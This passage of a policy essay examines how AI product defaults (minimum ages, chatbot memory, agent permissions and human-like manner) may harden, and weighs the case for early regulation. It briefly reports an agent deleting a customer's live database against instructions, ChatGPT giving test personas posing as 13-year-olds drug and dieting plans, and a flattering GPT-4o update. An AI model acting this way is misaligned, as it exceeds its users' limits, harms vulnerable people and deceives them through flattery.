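OpenAI's system gives users the teen version when it cannot confidently predict their age, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. COPPA gave companies a reason not to identify which users were children. OpenAI now tries to identify them and applies the result to existing accounts, unlike Google, which left existing accounts unchanged when it introduced automatic deletion of search history.

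OpenAI accepts that its age predictions are imperfect, and even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system correctly identifies 90 of them but misclassifies 5 per cent of the 900 adults. It would then put 135 people in the teen version, and 45 of them, a third, would be adults. OpenAI also shows no advertisements to accounts it considers under 18, so it loses some income for each teenager it identifies.

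### What the lawsuits and new laws change

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings contributed to a false appearance of safety. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users were children. Florida had brought a similar case in June. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

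The states argue that an age rating is a promise of safety, which is how many parents once understood Facebook's limit of 13. If the states win on this point, a company that sets an age limit may have to show that its product is suitable for people of that age. No court has yet decided the claims.

New laws have mostly regulated what children encounter and left the minimum age unchanged. In September 2026 California passed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law requires companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing social conversation, to limit children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Only a parent can change these settings, according to the California State Senate. Chatbot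 companies will learn a child's age bracket from a signal that an earlier California law requires, much as Meta has proposed for social media.

Many parents will probably leave the limits as they are. But a teenager who wants a third hour has a strong reason to keep asking, so the time limit could be what Willis called a slippery default.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The California State Assembly reports that trade associations opposed it unless legislators made it less prescriptive, and that one group argued it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. Both positions fit the companies' interests, because a large developer that already predicts its users' ages can comply more cheaply than a new one.

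AI companies have only partly copied the minimum age of 13, but parents already know the number from social media. Teenagers are the group most likely to resist a higher minimum. A 2025 Common Sense Media study, cited by Ortutay (2026) in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, found that more than 70 per cent of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for companionship and that half used them regularly. Others use them for schoolwork.

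Evidence of harm comes mainly from individual deaths and from tests. Ortutay describes a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use or extreme diets. The test is good evidence that the 2025 safeguards failed, but it doesn't show how many real teenagers received such advice or whether 16 would be a better age limit than 13.

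### Memory of past conversations

A chatbot with memory stores notes or passages from earlier conversations and inserts them into the text the model receives in later ones. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March can ask for a recipe in June and get one without nuts. The model doesn't change, so a company can erase a memory far more easily than it can remove the effects of training.

OpenAI's rivals copied ChatGPT's memory feature within about two years. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024. The feature at first relied on short saved notes, but in April 2025 it began to draw on all of a user's past chats. Google gave Gemini a similar feature that August and switched it on by default, and Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers in October.

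AI companies have been more cautious about other sources of information. When Google let Gemini draw on Gmail and Google Photos in January 2026, it left the connection off until the user turned it on. OpenAI asked free users in Europe to opt in to the broader form of chat memory, but enabled it automatically for free users elsewhere who already had memory on. European privacy law is the most likely reason for the difference.

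The companies have given parents some control over what chatbots remember about children. OpenAI lets a parent switch off memory on a linked teenager's account, an option it had announced in *Building towards age prediction*. New York has gone further. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said a law she signed in October 2026 bars chatbots from keeping sensitive information about a minor's physical or mental health. A chatbot that remembers everything by default will have to make an exception for a New York teenager's account of an eating disorder.

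Few outside businesses need chatbot memory to be on, but users come to depend on it more over time. Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about her health, job and family would have to repeat much of it to a rival chatbot. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for importing memories from other chatbots, which should make switching easier if people use them.

Chatbot memory saves people from repeating themselves, but there is little public evidence on how many know what their chatbot remembers or would choose to have it remember things. Usage figures will not show this, just as they did not for search engines.

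OpenAI could switch off ChatGPT's memory, but deleting what it had already stored would take away something many users valued. Keeping the old memories and only stopping new ones would protect new users more than existing ones.

### What agents may do without asking

An agent is an AI system that acts on a user's computer or accounts, for example by editing files, running programs or placing orders. Its permissions determine which of these actions need approval.

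Early agents from the leading developers asked for permission before most consequential steps. OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025 to use websites on a person's behalf, asked the user to confirm before placing an order or sending an email. Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent released the following month, could read files without asking, but by default it needed approval to edit them or run most commands.

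When AI agents ask for permission, people get used to saying yes. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. It had found earlier that new users used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some were probably watching and stepping in instead of approving each action beforehand.

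A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because careful users can also approve almost every request. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and one of them would delete important data. A careful user would refuse that one and approve the other 199, or 99.5 per cent. A user who approved everything without reading would reach 100 per cent and lose the data. A useful test would mix a few harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many people refused them.

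Cookie banners and AI agents' permission requests both interrupt people who want to get on with something else. But refusing an agent's request usually stops work that the user asked for, whereas refusing cookies takes only a few seconds. Approving an agent's request is therefore an even weaker sign of a considered decision than accepting cookies.

Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which a second AI model checks most actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Users make one decision, to turn the mode on, instead of many small ones. This could be safer than relying on a tired person to click "yes", provided that the second model blocks dangerous actions that the person would have approved.

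When something goes wrong, the contract puts most of the risk on the user. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all "Actions" taken on their behalf and warn that these may not work as intended. Where the law allows, the terms also cap the company's liability at six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Under that cap, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 if an agent destroyed a year's work.

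In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. In their lawsuits against OpenAI, states also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also note that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests its agents.

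Agents are also the AI products that businesses are most likely to come to depend on. A software firm might have an agent fix faults overnight, when nobody is there to approve its commands. If the agent's developer made it ask before every command again, the work would stop at the first request, and the firm would have to hire someone for the night or drop the service. The developer can change the setting in minutes, but its customers would need much longer to adjust.

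So far, defaults for how often an agent checks with its user mainly affect programmers and their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI began to introduce Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, which will expose many more people to these defaults for the first time. Their expectations are still open to change, which may not be true of experienced programmers.

### How human a chatbot seems

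Disclosure is the easier half of this question, because adding a notice costs a developer almost nothing and honest businesses have no reason to rely on leaving it out. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think they are human. The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2026 on AI systems that interact with people, unless it is obvious that they are machines.

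A notice that a chatbot is AI may do little for someone who already knows. Most people who confide in ChatGPT are aware that it is software, and some become attached to it anyway. How a chatbot behaves may matter more. A chatbot labeled as AI can still call itself "I", remember a birthday and write that it has missed the user.

Apple's Siri had a name, a voice and a stock of jokes in 2011. Today's chatbots adopted the conversational style and made it far more convincing. The state lawsuits allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. They thus accuse the company of choosing the default for profit, as browser makers did with cookies. A friendly manner can also make a product easier to use, so it does not prove that motive on its own.

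OpenAI has changed this default for teenagers. Its teen version must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. In an interview quoted in *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that "the model shouldn't call itself a friend". Google has added filters for minors that try to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions. The two companies now have similar rules for minors, while adults keep the more human version. ChatGPT users with a verified date of birth move to the adult version automatically when they turn 18.

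From 1 January 2027, New York will bar developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human in conversations with minors. LaCasse reports that the law prohibits 12 kinds of feature, including this one, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that the law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. For example, if a 15-year-old writes that her dog has died, a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry" is being polite, but the reply could also imply that it has feelings.

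Two changes to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, suggest how quickly people get used to a chatbot's manner. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. In August it replaced the model, by then more than a year old, with GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

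The comparison is imperfect, because the first change removed unpopular behaviour that had lasted a few days and the second removed a model some people loved. But OpenAI had full technical control in both cases, and the difference was how much users had come to rely on what it removed.

### What an update can change

Anthropic's terms let it change its services at any time without notice, and other developers can also change a hosted chatbot for all users at once. Carmakers and camera makers can rarely do this with their products. The table separates changes a company can make in an update from those that would take longer.

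| Default | What the company could change overnight | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 13 | The limit in its terms and its age checks | Teenagers' habits and their use of chatbots for schoolwork |
| Memory on | Whether the chatbot stores and uses new facts | Moving years of personal context elsewhere |
| Agents that act without approval | Which actions need permission | Rebuilding work that runs with nobody present |
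| Human-like manner | The model's instructions and tone | The attachments people have formed |

Of the four defaults, agents' permissions look the most likely to become fixed because other companies' income depends on them, and the disclosure notice looks the least likely. The minimum age and the human-like manner depend more on users, who are numerous but less organised than businesses. Chatbots have also had little time to gain defenders in either group.

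### The case that nothing has settled yet

Anyone who doubts that these defaults are hardening can point to how often companies change them.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Google opens its chatbot to teenagers | Wider access |
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets ChatGPT draw on all past chats | More data used |
| April 2025 | Google announces Gemini for under-13s | Wider access |
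| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Narrower access |
| March 2026 | Anthropic lets a second model approve Claude Code's actions | Fewer human approvals |
| July 2026 | Anthropic introduces age and identity checks | Narrower access |
| August 2026 | OpenAI moves under-18s to a teen version | More protection |

These seven changes happened in less than three years and went in both directions. The leading browsers, by contrast, accepted third-party cookies by default for about 15 years before Europe required consent. A company that has reversed itself once can presumably do so again, and Google's and Anthropic's different age limits show that competition has not forced every company to adopt the same policy.

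This is a good argument against treating any of the four as permanent, but a list of changes leaves out what stayed the same, such as ChatGPT's minimum age of 13 and, for most adults, its memory and conversational manner. The protective changes in the table all concern age, and two of them followed deaths and lawsuits. Companies made the other changes without that kind of pressure, because each gave people more to do with the product.

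Extending access is also harder to undo than restricting it. Google can open Gemini to 12-year-olds by emailing their parents, but closing it to them three years later would take a homework tool away from families who had come to rely on it.

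## Should AI rules come early? The argument premise by premise

The case for regulating AI products soon, before their defaults harden, has four premises:

1. Consequential defaults harden fast.
2. Changing them later costs much more than choosing differently at the start.
3. Regulators can tell early which defaults matter.
4. A mistaken early rule is easier to undo than a hardened default.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should want early rules. Collingridge accepted premise 2 but largely denied premise 3, since he thought change was easy only before anyone knew enough to ask for it.

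### Do consequential defaults harden fast?

Outside businesses come to depend on some early defaults, but not all of them. Many advertising networks came to rely on third-party cookies during the fourteen months that the IETF spent on its standard. But no outside business came to need the name "Autopilot" in the eleven years that Tesla used it, and Tesla dropped the name within weeks of an order.

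A sceptic can object that the cookie default is famous because it hardened into a norm. Companies set thousands of defaults that never matter and that nobody writes about, so a list of memorable cases makes hardening look more common than it is.

The premise covers only consequential defaults, though, and many of these matter because other firms build on them. Where firms can do that without asking anyone, as advertisers did with cookies, a few years are enough for a default to become a norm. Among AI defaults, agents' permissions fit this pattern best. Minimum ages and a chatbot's manner fit it less well, so the premise supports early rules for only some AI defaults.

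### Does a later change cost much more?

The European Union has required consent to tracking since 2009, yet most of the consent banners that Dimova and colleagues checked still had no reject button in 2024. But in Britain, employers began enrolling staff in pensions 24 years after the old default began, and most workers stayed in.

Waiting can even make a rule cheaper to comply with. By the time California banned shared default passwords, many router makers already printed a unique password on each router's label. But neither the password ban nor pension enrolment took income away from an organised industry.

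*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) explains why that matters by describing regulation as a race between a policymaker who is learning about a technology and an industry that is gaining political power. As the industry grows, it acquires employees who vote, money to donate and perhaps public sympathy. By the time the policymaker knows which rule is best, she may no longer be able to pass it. Callander gives the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

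His chapter is a theoretical sketch with no data on how quickly this power grows, but it fits the dispute over cookies, in which the engineers had identified the problem before the networks organised. The premise is therefore sound for defaults that other businesses earn money from, and weaker for other defaults.

### Can regulators tell early which defaults matter?

In 1996 people at the IETF were right about the danger of third-party cookies but did not expect advertisers' opposition. Congress chose the age of 13 without knowing that social networks would adopt it as their minimum age.

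Hindsight also makes early warnings look clearer than they were, because people remember the ones that came true. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, Winter and Bullock stress how hard such forecasts are. For more than a decade, they note, forecasters underestimated solar power, repeatedly predicting that growth would level off while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. Europe's AI Act had a similar problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and Parliament and the Council had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

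The speed of AI development makes prediction harder still. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that their time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, a regulator who decided how often agents should ask for permission would be dealing a year later with agents that could handle tasks about ten times as long.

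METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the estimate measures what models can do, not how much people rely on them. Contracts and habits may change far more slowly than model capabilities. Fast progress also supports both sides of the argument, because it makes waiting dangerous but causes early rules to go out of date quickly.

However, regulators may not need to forecast the harm. They can find out from firms which of them would lose income if a default changed. This test would have identified third-party cookies by early 1997. But it shows only which defaults will be hard to change, and some of those are harmless or useful, so the premise is about half true.

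### Is a mistaken rule easier to undo?

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and compliance creates groups with an interest in keeping them. One of their examples is a California flammability rule for furniture fabric, which became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms people understood only later.

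The earlier cases support them. The age threshold of 13 has lasted since 1998, and an industry now supplies consent banners. Rules, like defaults, become harder to change as other people come to depend on them.

The AI Act is the best evidence on the other side, because legislators amended it before all of it applied. Its duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material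 and non-consensual intimate images.

The whole process took just over eight months. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, which favours early action, had predicted that the Act would be hard to amend and warned that it might be premature. At METR's rate, though, time horizons grow almost fivefold in eight months.

The amendment mostly delayed the Act's requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. National Law Review (2026) also warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment therefore shows that legislators can postpone a mistaken rule quickly, but not that they can easily repeal one.

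The cookie reforms in the same package are a more telling comparison. The Commission proposed them on the same day as the AI changes. By June the AI half was almost finished, but Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was still deleting parts of the data half. The cookie rules have not yet changed. Publishers and banner suppliers had spent years adapting to them, whereas the high-risk AI duties had not begun. This dependence on existing rules probably explains only part of the difference, because the August deadline also hurried the AI negotiators, and postponing a duty is simpler than redesigning a consent system.

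### The American export controls

The United States used a much faster instrument, export controls. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers could ask the government to assess unreleased models. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier.

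Both models were available again on 1 July. By then OpenAI had agreed to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

A government can evidently act within days if it already has the legal power and needs to reach only one company. It could also reverse itself in 19 days, far faster than any legislature. But hardly anyone could have depended on a three-day-old model, so the episode is poor evidence that governments could withdraw a model that businesses had used for years.

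The speed also made policy unpredictable. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an administration that says AI should not be regulated but has repeatedly intervened in individual companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary, while noting that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. OpenAI was worried that a hurried measure would become a norm. It said that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

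Premise 4 is the weakest of the four. New rules and new defaults are both easy to change, and both become harder to change as people adapt to them. A rule should therefore be compared with a default of the same age, and it is unclear from the cases which is easier to change. Legislators have one advantage, since they can write an expiry date into a rule.

### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known advocate of letting companies try things first. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". In his view, people who want a restriction should have to show that serious harm is likely, and society can deal with other problems if they appear.

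One of his reasons is that a government that plans for every worst case prevents the best cases too, and that nobody sees the products companies never made. He also argues that people learn from mistakes, including serious ones, and adapt to new technology, often by developing habits and norms that no regulator would have thought of. He thinks education, social pressure and existing law can usually deal with the remaining problems.

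Thierer accepts precaution where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, citing restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) applied the general argument to AI, contrasting America's "try-first" approach with Europe's "regulate-first" one. He credited decisions made in the 1990s for American leadership in computing, and asked Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models. He also noted that Colorado had delayed its AI law because of the law's costs and confusing provisions.

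Dickinson and Frazier would rely on the courts in the meantime. Judges can apply negligence and defamation law to AI without new statutes, and lawsuits reveal facts about failures that nobody could have predicted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, also argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the reasons for it.

These are good reasons not to regulate a technology as a whole, but they are less convincing for a default that is about to become a norm. In 1996 the harm from third-party cookies was hypothetical, intangible and distant, so under Thierer's criteria regulators would have waited. Evidence of harm came only after the default had become a norm. Thierer could reply that the wait was worth it because advertising paid for much of the web, but nobody has calculated whether that benefit outweighed the harm.

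Thierer trusts people to adapt, but users who don't object to a default may have adapted to it or may never have noticed it, like the third of search users who seemed never to think about theirs. He also lists reversible harm as a reason against precaution. But a default that is reversible at first can become irreversible while everyone waits, so regulators would have to apply his criteria repeatedly.

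### A model of irreversible damage

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to study how fast a society should adopt a technology like AI. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

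A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector cannot go back, and *L* is the long-run loss if it is stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so waiting makes adoption safer.

Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck. The damage in each would be between one and five times what it produces. The new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year. Putting these numbers into the rule gives the following path:

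| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% |

If the new technology instead raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology should be adopted more slowly because in the model it also does more damage, and its benefits keep growing for so long that a few years' delay loses relatively little of them.

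Companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing its use, or banning it early on in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The results depend on the assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and a sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. If the damage were smaller than the benefits, faster growth would speed up adoption. The 20 per cent is also a rough figure, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model concerns a whole technology, so applying it to a single default is an analogy.

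The most disputed assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from real use. Suppose a new AI feature is worth 10 a year but has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it causes 25 a year in damage. On average it loses 2.5 a year (10 − 0.5 × 25), so a cautious regulator would keep it off the market.

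If one year of use would reveal the truth, the answer can change:

- If the regulator can withdraw the feature, the first year loses 2.5 on average. In the second year there is a 50 per cent chance that the feature is safe and earns 10, which adds 5. The total is a gain of 2.5, so the regulator should allow it.
- If nobody can withdraw it, there is also a 50 per cent chance of a second year at a net loss of 15, which subtracts 7.5. The total is a loss of 5, so the regulator should not allow it.

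Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. Reversibility is therefore central to both papers, though they differ on where knowledge comes from.

AI defaults vary in whether their harms can be found in advance and whether their effects can be reversed. Researchers can test whether an agent deletes files it should have kept before anyone uses it, but they can hardly learn how years of friendly conversation with AI affect teenagers until teenagers have had those conversations. A company can switch off memory for new chats, but it cannot remove someone's words from a model already trained on them. Waiting to learn more before making rules makes the most sense when a default's harm appears only in use and the company can reverse its effects.

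### A worked example

A simple inequality puts the two risks side by side. A regulator should act early if

*c* + *eW* < *p*(*H* + *R*)

The left side is the expected cost of a rule now, and the right side is the expected cost of waiting. Suppose the default is an agent that acts without asking, and the costs are in millions of pounds:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of the rule in the early period | 5 |
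| *e* | Chance that the rule is wrongly aimed | 0.3 |
| *W* | Cost of undoing it if so | 20 |
| *p* | Chance that the default is harmful | 0.4 |
| *H* | Harm done while the regulator waits | 10 |
| *R* | Cost of reversing the default later | 10 or 30 |

The rule costs 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11. If only a few programmers use the agent, reversal might cost 10, and waiting costs 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 8, so the regulator should wait. If many firms will soon have work running overnight, reversal might cost 30, and waiting costs 0.4 × (10 + 30) = 16, so the regulator should act. Acting becomes the better choice once the reversal cost, *R*, passes 17.5, even though the default is no more harmful.

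The result is sensitive to guesses. With *R* at 30, a regulator who put the chance of harm, *p*, at 0.25 instead of 0.4 would find that the right side equals 10, and should wait. Nobody can measure *p* that precisely for a new product.

The formula also leaves out several things that mattered in the cases, including the possibility that an early rule doesn't fully work. If the rule prevented only half of the harm and half of the later cost, its benefit would fall from 16 to 8, below the cost of 11. Europe's consent rule shows how far a rule's effect can fall short of its purpose.

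Another assumption is that a regulator who waits will eventually reverse a harmful default. If Callander is right about political power, that may never happen, and the harm would then continue well beyond *H*. But an early rule may prevent the use that would have shown people whether the default was harmful. Adding the losses together also hides who bears them.

### Options between acting and waiting

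A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend one for any AI statute because it makes supporters show that the rule has worked. In the example, if a sunset clause cut the cost of undoing a mistake from 20 to 5, the rule's expected cost would fall from 11 to 6.5. The regulator should then act even if reversing the default later would cost only 10.

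Sunset clauses are weak because of when the renewal vote happens. If an industry gains political power as it grows, it will be stronger when a rule expires than when the rule passed, so good rules may lapse along with bad ones. Companies may also wait for the expiry date instead of redesigning their products. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will have the patience such laws need.

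They also suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until an agency has the staff and tests to enforce it. The AI Act used calendar dates instead, and legislators had to move one of them in the last week before it arrived.

Reporting duties burden companies less than rules on the defaults themselves, but they also achieve less. Winter and Bullock want governments to build up expertise now and regulate later if they need to. They recommend transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute, and they expect the burden on companies to be negligible. Reports could provide the data missing from the inequality, such as how many businesses run agents without approval. But a default keeps getting harder to change while companies report on it, and Dickinson and Frazier warn that disclosures are only paperwork if the agency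 has nobody who can assess them.

Legislators could also require a protective default for a product's first few years. For its first two years on sale, for example, an agent might have to ask before deleting data or spending money. Like Safari's early limits on third-party cookies, the default would apply before any business relied on the alternative. Relaxing it later would rarely reduce outside businesses' existing income.

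Such a default would be slippery if companies could keep asking users to change it. It would also work badly if people approved every request without reading it, as some users of Claude Code may do. And it would slow down learning from real use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a partial answer, in which a regulator first decides whether to release a system at once or test it in a limited trial, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. A trial of the less protective setting with some users would work in a similar way.

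Governments can also try to keep later changes easy to make, as Collingridge advised. Gans (2024) recommended in a newspaper commentary that they look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. Tools for moving chatbot memories to a rival service are a small example. Just Security points out that a government relying on this approach alone may act too late.

Finally, legislators can write a rule now that takes effect when something measurable happens. The American executive order provides part of such a trigger by telling national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system could use the benchmark to identify dangerous models. But companies cannot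 plan around a secret trigger, and the government reportedly finished the wider framework in August 2026 and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Triggers based on ability or computing power also go out of date. Dickinson and Frazier complain that some American bills set computing-power thresholds that many more models than intended have passed or soon will pass. If METR's rate continued, a rule triggered at ten times today's time horizon would take effect in about a year. That would be useful if legislators had chosen the right rule in advance, since they could hardly write and pass a good one within a year.

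A trigger could instead be based on dependence. A duty to keep human approval for certain actions might begin once a set number of businesses let agents take those actions without approval. The number would have to be low, because each of those businesses would have a reason to oppose the rule.
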